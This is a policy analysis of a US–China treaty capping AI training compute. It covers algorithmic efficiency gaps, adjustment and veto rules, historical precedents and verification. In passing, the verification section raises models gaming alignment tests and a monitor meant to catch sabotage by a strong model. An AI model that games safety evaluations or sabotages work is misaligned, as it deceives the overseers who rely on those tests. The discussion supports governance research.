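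With equal compute, the remaining gap depends on whose algorithms are better. The best available clue is the lag between American and Chinese models, but reports on it conflict. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the performance gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. But Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

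A gap of a few percentage points on a benchmark can't be converted into months, because strong models' scores cluster near the top of most tests. Parrack describes an American research lead of a few months. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said the gap may be widening. Epoch's own capabilities index had shown a fairly steady lag up to April.

If the lag came entirely from algorithms, a three-month lag would make the leader 1.3 times as efficient at g = 3 and 1.6 times at g = 6. A nine-month lag would make it 2.3 and 3.8 times as efficient, respectively. The factor of 2 in the example is therefore a reasonable guess for the United States and China, but it could be too high because some of the lag must come from having fewer chips.

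The power with less compute may even have the more efficient methods. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much compute to train as the later DeepSeek-R1, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese developers as leaner and American ones as reliant on plentiful chips. If that were generally true, a low common ceiling could put China ahead. However, R1's developers benefited from copying an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that at least one American company also needs much less compute than people had assumed.

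### How fast methods spread

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the standard account of who gains when training gets cheaper. More developers can afford to train a model of a given quality (the "access effect"), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). Because the biggest spenders also get better models, they stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to the developers behind them.

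The exception in Pilz and colleagues' model is a task with a maximum performance. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from a better method and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues had natural limits like this in mind, but an efficiency-indexed ceiling would impose the same pattern by law, because it would stop the performance effect for anyone at the ceiling while the access effect continued for everyone below it.

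Their basic model also assumes that all developers get each improvement at the same time, and they explain why this is unrealistic. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design in 2019 and almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. New methods from the leading companies now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

The resulting delay determines the gap under a common ceiling. If the trailing power obtains every method d years after the leader, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the leader stays ahead by a factor of gᵈ. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure prediction system, within seven months of its release. A new training run might add three months, for a total delay of ten months. The leader would then be ahead by a factor of about 2.5 if g = 3, or 4.5 if g = 6.

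If the parties slowed algorithmic research so that g fell to 1.5, the same delay would leave a gap of only 1.4. A trailing power therefore has more to gain from limits on research than from the falling ceiling, provided the leader obeys them.

Copying also works in both directions. American companies read Chinese papers and can study open Chinese models, so Epoch AI doubts that copying helps the side with less compute enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage. It doubts even more that this side will invent methods faster, because testing new methods takes compute, the richer companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and some methods save more compute in larger runs. A common ceiling removes the advantage of larger runs, because both sides then train at the same scale.

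Distillation is different because it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. A ceiling could remove much of this help for two reasons. First, if the ceiling holds back the leader's best model, the follower has a weaker teacher. The AI Futures Project cites this as a reason to slow American companies even without a treaty, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Second, under Aguirre's counting rule, the compute behind the original model counts towards the copy. A model trained at the ceiling has used the whole allowance, so any distilled copy of it would be illegal.

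### The advantage in running models

A ceiling on each training run does not limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run. Parrack argues that most of the American advantage lies in the number of copies. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, enough to set several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker.

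The ratio can exceed nine. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, China would have half a unit left for running models and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes the United States matches China only once, as a country. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14.

Reasoning models also perform better with more compute per answer, so if two countries had identical models at the ceiling, the one with more compute to run them might achieve more.

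The advantage carries over into research. Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments run in parallel are less useful than the same number run in sequence. If this relationship, which is close to a square-root rule, also held for whole countries, a ratio of 9 to 1 would make American research about three times as fast. The leader would then keep finding better algorithms under the ceiling, which is the condition for the gap in the example to grow to 6.

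Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper on diffusion, had made a similar point for RAND. Companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China has enough for some impressive training runs. It has much less left for serving customers, trying out many approaches and supporting several competing developers.

Aguirre's draft is unusual in limiting how fast a developer may run a model, but it sets the limit at about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. Horinger could not reach that speed even with all its chips, while Colossus 2 could run 11 models that fast at once.

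### Reasons to accept or refuse

A fixed ceiling is very attractive to a country with an ambitious chip programme because it prevents the leader from pulling away by building ever larger clusters. Every chip the trailing power adds then narrows the gap, until its largest run reaches the ceiling. Without a ceiling, it would have to grow faster than the leader to catch up.

However, the trailing power may expect to become the leader. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it considers the longer run much more uncertain because China might eventually catch up in chip production. A trailing power that expected to take the lead would be accepting a limit just before it could exceed it. If it did not expect to, export controls would still keep it below the ceiling for years while the leader trained at the limit. Either way, the leader would keep its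 advantage in running models.

The best argument for a falling ceiling is that it quickly gives the trailing power equality in training compute, without requiring it to build anything. Export controls on chips also matter much less for the largest models. This is most valuable to a government that thinks it is losing the race for chips, or that fears what the leader might do with a much stronger model. If it also fears losing control of AI, it gains from holding both sides at a level that people understand.

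The strongest argument for refusing a falling ceiling is that a government can build chips with money and engineers but can't obtain a rival's secret methods that way. Under a falling ceiling, the capability of the largest permitted run would depend on those methods, and having more chips would not improve it. A falling ceiling also helps countries further behind. As the permitted run gets cheaper, India, France or a large company could reach the same ceiling, and China would lose its lead over them while still trailing the United States in algorithms. A trailing power that is confident in its own researchers could accept this, particularly if the treaty required the leader to publish its methods.

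A rising ceiling offers a way out of permanent restriction, which should appeal to any country that regards AI as essential to its development. If the ceiling starts well below what the trailing power can train, the early rises don't weaken its relative position. The trailing power could also benefit from safety methods that somebody else paid for.

The later rises would favour whoever has spare chips ready to use. A trailing power might also be unable to check the evidence for a rise, because that evidence would come from models it can't examine. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and that the US government restricted a later version to approved American users. A government in that position would want its own inspectors to confirm each milestone,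 and it would want a say in when the ceiling rises.

Recent history gives China reason to distrust any compute limit, including all three designs. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that researchers first proposed compute controls as a general safeguard against misuse, and that US policymakers then aimed them almost entirely at China, starting with the export controls of October 2022. In April 2025, the United States also banned sales of the H20, a chip useful for running models that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

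Some American supporters of talks want to keep that advantage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants both an agreement with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" and tighter export controls. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028 and thinks engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed in the one where America has defended its compute advantage. Beijing could easily see an equal ceiling offered on those terms as a way to lock in the American lead in everything the ceiling leaves out.

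Parrack concludes from the same numbers that the United States can slow down without much harm to its position. If its main strength is a lead of several years in compute, giving up a few months in research matters little. That makes an American offer to slow down more believable but less valuable to China, because the United States would be giving up the advantage that matters least to it.

### What Chinese officials and experts have said

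Chinese officials have rejected an American-led slowdown but have not rejected limits in general. When Amodei first proposed pacing, in a September essay, he also asked for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Guo was responding to the whole essay, so his reply does not show how he would have answered a proposal for equal limits without the chip controls.

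Guo gave a fuller answer the next day, when a reporter asked about the American calls to slow down and China's view of the risks. *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes him as saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI from getting out of control. He said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, that no country or company can find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Chinese authorities had released the third version of their AI safety framework the day before. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security had published an essay that same weekend on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

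The most encouraging statement came from Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States. In an interview after the September summit, he said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of engaging in an arms race, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He did not say what the brakes would act on, so he could have meant a compute ceiling, a rule about incidents or only a metaphor.

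Commentary in the state press has been more hostile. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argue that both sides of the American debate over slowing down want to contain China. Lian Jye Su, an outside analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and treats AI as a core part of its sovereignty. But the experts in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) also argue for cooperation, on the grounds that winning the race would not protect the winner from the risks.

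The most specific remarks came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong jointly organised by universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "Development is paramount." Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao wanted restrictions to target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, not AI progress as a whole.

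Such a rule depends on what a system can do and would allow a large but well-behaved model, whereas a compute ceiling stops the model before anyone can observe its behaviour. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is a weakness of relying on observed behaviour. Supporters of compute ceilings start from the same problem, but Kanchwala does not report that Xue proposed a ceiling.

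Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. Relying on evidence would be consistent with a compute ceiling tied to safety milestones, but any ceiling would conflict with letting market forces set the pace. He praised civil aviation for combining strict safety rules with innovation and called for mandatory incident reporting.

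These reported statements show that senior Chinese figures object to American companies setting the pace and to safety proposals that come with chip controls. None of them addresses a common compute ceiling, let alone one that moves with algorithmic efficiency or safety milestones, so they are not evidence either way on whether China would accept an equal ceiling.

The new bilateral dialogue would be the obvious place to ask, but MacCarthy and Schonander want it to stay a technical exchange that excludes trading concessions, export controls and limits on development. Xie had expected another round in November. Kanchwala says the dialogue's current status is unclear and reports that the US Treasury secretary and the Chinese vice-premier did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on it at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

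## Who moves the ceiling, and by what rule

The United States and China could agree on a starting ceiling and still disagree about who may change it. The adjustment rule determines when the ceiling moves, by how much and who decides, and within a few years it can matter more than the starting number. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after 2.1 years a ceiling fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP allows more effective compute than one that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and was lowered in proportion to efficiency gains.

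### Four adjustment rules

A schedule fixed in advance is the simplest rule. The treaty might set the ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year, 3.3 × 10²⁴ in the second and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in the third. Nobody has to decide anything after signing, but the parties have to guess how fast algorithms will improve.

An automatic formula replaces that guess with a measurement. The parties agree on an equation, such as C(0) / E(t), and on the tests used to measure E(t). The ceiling then changes with the test results, though the parties can still disagree about the tests.

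An expert body can assess questions that do not fit into a formula, such as whether a safety case is sound. Its power depends on whether its decisions take effect automatically or need the governments' approval.

Under renegotiation, only the governments can change the ceiling. They meet to agree on a new number, and each can refuse any change.

### A breakthrough, a disputed milestone and a veto

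Suppose a company discovers a training method that needs only a seventh of the compute, about as large a gain as the transformer brought. If the ceiling falls on a fixed schedule, the permitted effective compute jumps to seven times what the parties intended and stays seven times too high, because the remaining cuts only offset ordinary progress. If a formula ties the ceiling to measured efficiency, the ceiling comes back down at the next measurement. Before then, the company might fit in four 90-day training runs if measurements are yearly, but only one if they are quarterly.

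An expert body could cut the ceiling within days of learning about the method. In a renegotiation, the company's own government would have to give up an advantage it had just gained, so it would have good reason to drag out the talks. None of the four rules helps while the method is secret.

Suppose a developer presents a monitor that seems to catch sabotage by its strongest model, and only one of the two governments accepts the evidence. A schedule would raise the ceiling on the planned date whether or not the monitor worked. A formula can settle the matter only if the milestone is a number, such as a detection rate, and developers will then train towards that number. An expert body suits this case best, if both governments trust the experts. In a renegotiation, the doubting government might demand an unrelated concession, such as looser chip controls, in return for its consent.

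Schedules and formulas keep working even if one party blocks every change, since they need no further consent. But that party could deprive a formula of data by hiding its training methods from the testers. The treaty could discourage this by assuming rapid algorithmic progress, say sixfold a year, for any party that withholds data. The resulting cut in the ceiling would have to apply to that party alone. Otherwise, a government that wanted a lower ceiling for everyone could withhold its data to get one.

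An expert body whose decisions need every government's approval is no better than renegotiation here. Even if its decisions take effect automatically, a government can block the experts' appointment. The United States did this at the World Trade Organization by blocking new members of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear any appeals.

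| Rule | Sudden breakthrough | Disputed milestone | One party blocks every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Ceiling stays too high | The date decides, whatever the evidence | Planned changes continue |
| Automatic formula | Ceiling falls at the next measurement | Works only for numerical milestones | Changes continue if the data do |
| Expert body | Fast cut, if the experts know about it | Experts decide | Depends on vetoes and appointments |
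| Renegotiation | The discoverer's government gains by delay | Governments bargain | Nothing changes |

### What happens if nobody agrees

When two governments each have a veto, a new rule takes effect only if both prefer it to the default, which is what happens to the ceiling if they fail to agree. Under the default, the ceiling can stay at the same number of FLOP, keep falling, or lapse.

A cautious government would most want a ceiling that falls as algorithms become more efficient, then a fixed ceiling, and least of all no ceiling. An ambitious government would want better models, so it would prefer a fixed ceiling to a falling one, but it would also fear an unrestricted race.

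| Default | What the two governments get | Who has the stronger hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling stays | A ceiling that stays put | The ambitious government, which vetoes every cut |
| Ceiling keeps falling | A falling ceiling | The cautious government, which vetoes any attempt to stop the cuts |
| Ceiling lapses | Either ceiling, or none if talks fail | Whoever fears an unrestricted race less |

The preferences are the same in each row, and only the default changes the outcome. If the ceiling lapses, both governments lose, so they have a strong incentive to reach a deal. But each may hold out for its favourite version, and if they misjudge each other, the treaty ends even though neither wanted it to.

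Whether a government leads or trails in AI affects how much it benefits from each default, though it doesn't determine how cautious that government is. A ceiling that stays fixed by default favours a leader whose algorithms are improving faster, or a trailing power that is still below the ceiling. One that keeps falling by default favours a trailing power that is short of chips.

A lapse favours the leader, which would start the race with more chips and better models. The leader could therefore demand a concession at each renewal, such as more intrusive inspections or acceptance of its export controls. Its advantage would shrink if the trailing power used the treaty years to build up its chip industry, so a leader that expected this might prefer to let the treaty lapse early.

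Treaty renewal can be fragile, as nuclear arms control shows. Finke recounts that the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, with only a month to go. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. If an AI treaty had a known end date, companies could also plan to have new data centres ready by then, and opponents of the limit would have an obvious time to lobby against it.

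The advantages switch for increases. If raising the ceiling requires both governments to agree, the more cautious one can wait for better evidence or withhold consent to extract a favour.

A treaty could use different defaults for cuts and increases. The ceiling would fall by formula unless both governments voted to stop it, and rise only if both agreed. Deadlock would then never loosen the limit. But if a mistake in the formula made the ceiling fall too fast, the cautious government could block a correction. To reduce this risk, the parties could limit the formula to cutting the ceiling by at most a factor of ten before a required review, though they would still need a default in case the review ended without agreement.

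An ambitious government might not sign such a treaty, or might soon leave it. Exit terms therefore affect the bargaining as much as voting rules do. If a government can leave with few consequences, its threat to leave works almost like a veto. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Sanctions would be even less effective against the United States or China.

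### Decision procedures in the treaty drafts

Scher and colleagues put an Executive Council in charge of their agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. The council adopts changes by consensus, and without consensus the existing rule stands. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, including changes to the ceiling. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because short-term pressure can't easily weaken the limits. However, a single veto can also block a permanent cut to the ceiling.

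The 30-day emergency cut does not solve this problem. A government whose company made a breakthrough can veto an extension, in which case the old ceiling returns and the company has lost only a month. The council also appoints the director-general who makes emergency cuts, and it acts by consensus, so either government could leave the post empty.

But the draft also lets either government block individual runs above 10²² FLOP, because American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve each one in writing beforehand. China could stop an American company from using a breakthrough in a run of 10²³ FLOP, even if the United States had vetoed a lower ceiling. The United States could retaliate by refusing Chinese runs. In a serious dispute, the effective ceiling for both countries could drop to 10²² FLOP without a vote.

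The list of approved training methods has a similar effect. Developers may not use a new method in a monitored run until the technical body adds it, and either government can veto the addition. Known breakthroughs therefore stay out of larger runs by default. Under the draft, the ceiling formally stays the same by default, but in practice one government can restrict training much more easily than it can expand it.

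*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, has nearly the same limits but a very different council. Five of the council's 15 members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected for two-year terms. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by majority. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to change the ceiling over the objections of both the United States and China.

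Such a council could respond to a breakthrough even if the discoverer's government objected. But the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, would have to let other countries decide how powerful their models may be, and they would be unlikely to accept that. If both refused to obey a vote, the other members could do little about it. The two-member council fits the actual balance of power better but is easier to deadlock.

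The two drafts also differ on what happens when the agency doesn't respond. Under the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. An overworked agency would therefore unintentionally allow some runs that it would delay under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes an international agency that sets the limits in discussion with the signatories. The limits then have legal force in each country. Aguirre gives no voting rule and does not explain what happens if a signatory objects. By default, the ceiling does not rise.

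Aguirre uses the opposite default for the period before the treaty exists. The United States would first pause the largest runs on its own and tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not take similar steps. The threat is believable because the United States leads the race that would resume. It would put less pressure on China if China had caught up by then.

Finke's treaty ends after five years unless the parties accept conditions for raising the ceiling or agree on an extension. Finke suggests that approval from a subset of the signatories could be enough if unanimity seemed unachievable. This would stop minor parties outside the subset from blocking a decision, but if the subset excluded the United States or China, the others could raise the ceiling without that country's consent.

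| Proposal | Who decides | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Ceiling stays, but either can refuse runs above 10²² FLOP |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Majority of a 15-member council | Ceiling stays |
| *Keep the Future Human* | An agency, in discussion with signatories | No voting rule; ceiling stays until there is agreement to lift it |
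| Finke | All parties, or possibly a subset | Treaty ends unless the parties extend it |

### The missing procedure in Plan A

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments negotiate each step while each side can destroy the other's AI computing. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a disagreement before it reaches that point. In the plan's story, countries ban training practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which is supposed to settle disputes by procedure so that the outcome doesn't depend only on which country is stronger.

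The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight. Any procedure that Washington liked would tend to displease Beijing, and vice versa. With only two parties, nobody can break a tie, and neither government would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

One of the plan's authors defended handling disputes case by case, but offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The critic replied that governments might not sign without a procedure. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting the definite danger of a rival able to cripple the economy, in exchange for protection from a much less certain danger. The rival might also use this power for other reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' computing. And while radar can detect a missile launch, the warning of an AI disaster might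 come from a panel of experts who disagree.

The author's defence that Plan A would still improve on the present doesn't address the risk that governments will refuse to sign. The threat of mutual destruction would also do little to settle ordinary disputes, because neither government would plausibly wreck its own economy to stop the other from trying one new training method.

A default could fill part of the gap without a tie-breaking vote. If new training methods stayed off limits until both governments approved them, as they do under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody would use a method while the two presidents disagreed about it, and the side that wanted it would have to make the offer. This default would favour the more cautious government, so the two would still have to agree on it when they signed.

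### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of an international limit that governments designed to be adjustable. It restricts the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties can tighten a limit without negotiating a new treaty.

*Article 2*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, sets out the procedure. Expert panels assess the science, technology and economics, and the parties consider these assessments when deciding whether to make changes. The secretariat must receive a proposal early enough to circulate it at least six months before the meeting. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against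 it, and normally takes effect six months after notification.

The procedure worked well. The original treaty required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half the 1986 level by 1999. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how adjustments turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, lists adjustments from seven meetings, most recently the thirtieth.

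The original Montreal Protocol had a limit that fell by default. Under the 1987 text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the cut to 50% would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore insist on the cut. This is similar to the compute ceiling that falls unless both governments vote to stop it.

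Adjustments apply only to substances the protocol already covers. Adding others requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. DeSombre reports that by September 1999, 170 states had joined the protocol, but only 99 had accepted the amendments agreed in Copenhagen in 1992. A compute treaty could make the same distinction. Lowering the ceiling from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would be an adjustment, while adding a limit on pretraining loss would require an amendment.

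The timetable would be too slow for AI. A cut would take a year, with six months' notice before the meeting and another six months before the decision takes effect. If efficiency triples in that time, a cut based on efficiency at the time of the proposal would leave the ceiling three times too high. The parties could instead base the cut on a forecast or let it take effect at once.

The voting rule is a more basic problem. If only the United States and China have joined, a two-thirds majority requires both, so each has a veto. If other countries join, they can outvote one of the two powers, which would then have to obey or leave. Weighting the votes doesn't solve this. Until 1990, an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol needed support from countries that accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. A similar rule based on AI compute would give a veto to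 the United States but not to China.

A country that lost a vote on CFCs had to pay for different refrigerators, but it gave up no military advantage. DeSombre also notes that some of the main producers of the old chemicals developed the substitutes, and that American companies already under strict domestic rules wanted the same rules for their foreign competitors. A government under a compute ceiling would have no substitute for the capabilities it had to forgo.

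Small violations of the Montreal Protocol were also less dangerous than small violations of a compute ceiling could be. There was a thriving black market in CFCs, but damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so the treaty could succeed despite some smuggling. A single hidden training run could matter much more if it produced a model far stronger than anyone else's.

Money helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018) reports that the treaty's fund has contributed more than $3.8 billion since 1991. A compute treaty could similarly pay for monitoring equipment or give poorer countries access to permitted models. That might win over countries with no realistic chance of leading in AI, but China and the United States would be unlikely to trade a strategic advantage for a payment of this size.

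### US limits on supercomputer exports

American export controls on computers changed much faster than the ozone limits, and they loosened rather than tightened. The United States had restricted sales of powerful computers to rival countries since the Cold War. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

In the late 1990s, exporters had to notify the US government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China and Russia. Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush announced five increases, to 6,500, 12,500, 28,000, 85,000 and finally 190,000 MTOPS. In 2006 the government adopted a different measure of performance, and it later raised the limit under that measure too.

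The adjustment rule made increases easy because Congress did not have to approve them. The president had to justify each one to Congress and wait, at first for 180 days and later for 60, after which the new limit took effect unless Congress had passed a law against it.

Commercial pressure also pushed the limit upward. Ordinary business computers kept reaching it, so American companies faced paperwork on sales that foreign competitors might win. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the controls had become ineffective, partly because buyers could link several cheaper machines into a faster system.

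The limit rose 95-fold in two and a half years, far more than chips improved over that time. This suggests that when an official can move a limit at will, companies with sales at stake will push for a looser one. An efficiency-indexed ceiling would have to resist the same pressure, because it would need to fall as algorithms improve, and every developer at the ceiling would profit from keeping it where it was.

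The precedent has a serious flaw as a model for a treaty. Washington set these limits alone, and they applied only to what other countries could buy. Raising them let rivals buy better machines, while American laboratories could already use computers of any speed. Raising a common ceiling would let both powers train stronger models, so each would have to consider what the other might do with them. China also had no say in the export limits and is unlikely to accept a treaty that works the same way.

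### Movable thresholds in European and American law

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements, make this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, or six if they extend the deadline. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

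This default helps keep a threshold up to date, because the Commission can act without assembling a majority. But the threshold changes only if the Commission starts the process. Ansari still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, which suggests that the Commission had not used its power by then.

California's SB 53 has a weaker mechanism. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department will have to consider whether 10²⁶ is still low enough, given Anthropic's disclosure and its support for a threshold of 10²⁵.

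*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, mentions two American provisions that would have allowed faster updates. President Biden's executive order on AI authorised the commerce secretary to change its reporting threshold regularly, but President Trump revoked the order. California's SB 1047 would have given a new state office a similar power, but the governor vetoed the bill.

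The article recommends letting regulators change a threshold first and collect public comments afterwards, because slow updates have made legal definitions useless in other fast-moving fields. It also cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to conduct reviews when the law set a clear interval. Both points support a fixed review date with a power to act sooner. The article expresses more doubt about setting thresholds in effective compute, indexed to a given year much like prices adjusted for inflation, because there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

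Domestic regulators can move thresholds because companies have no veto. If the European Commission lowers its threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer that sells in the EU has to comply, challenge the decision in court or leave the market. No authority has such power over both the United States and China. A government that tolerates an unwelcome reporting rule might still refuse to let foreign officials decide how capable its models can be.

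## Whether rivals could trust the measurements

Governments that agree on an adjustment rule still have to trust the figures that go into it. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. With a moving ceiling, inspectors have to check that nobody trains above the limit, and somebody also has to check the evidence for changing it, such as an estimate of algorithmic efficiency or a safety case. Two governments could therefore accept each other's compute records and still dispute every change to the ceiling.

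### Checking that nobody exceeds the ceiling

Chips take up space, draw power and come from a few factories. According to a United Nations brief (2025), inspectors can measure compute in practical ways, such as by operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could show that it had stayed within a limit. The operator keeps a register of every job. Inspectors re-run some of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust and check that the results match. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

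Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which can perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their rated speed. If inspectors verify 90% of the chip-hours, the developer could hide a run of at most 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the rest, so the site can't have broken a ceiling of 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to verify about 97% for a ceiling of 10²⁴, and 99.7% for 10²³. They also have to add up the unverified chip-hours across sites, because a developer can spread one run over several data centres. Ten such sites, each with 10% unverified, could together reach 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

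Checking compliance gets harder as the ceiling falls, but rivals can still estimate the largest possible violation from the number of missing chips. A hidden cluster can't perform more operations than its chips allow.

Much of the equipment for this isn't ready. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Scher and Thiergart were fairly hopeful in 2024, because physical access to a site can often make up for missing technology.

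### Checking the evidence for a change

A training method may be a few hundred lines of code or an idea that a researcher remembers, and it uses no electricity until somebody runs it. Searching a company's files therefore can't rule out a secret method the way searching a warehouse can rule out hidden chips there. Inspectors also can't put an upper limit on how much compute an undiscovered method might save, which could be a factor of two or of twenty.

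A company can prove that it has a better method by training a model in front of inspectors, but a company that has no better method can't prove it.

A safety result is also harder to check because somebody has to judge it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about safety that anyone could confirm or refute. And when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them.

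In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. If a treaty had made this conclusion a milestone, one government could have cited METR's agreement while its rival cited the criticism of the evidence.

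Even a simple test score takes more checking than a count of chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors must confirm that they are testing the right model, protect both sides' secrets during the test, and have a test that works. Secure hardware could help confirm the model's identity and protect the secrets, but it can't improve a poor test.

Testing the finished model is not enough either. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. That access would also show them far more of the company's methods.

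### Who gains from a false report

Suppose both powers have a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the treaty lowers whenever either side's methods improve. The leader's researchers then triple efficiency. If the leader reports this, the ceiling falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its best permitted model is no better than before. If it conceals the gain, its effective compute triples. Reporting could also reveal the method to the rival, because inspectors may have to see how it works to confirm the gain.

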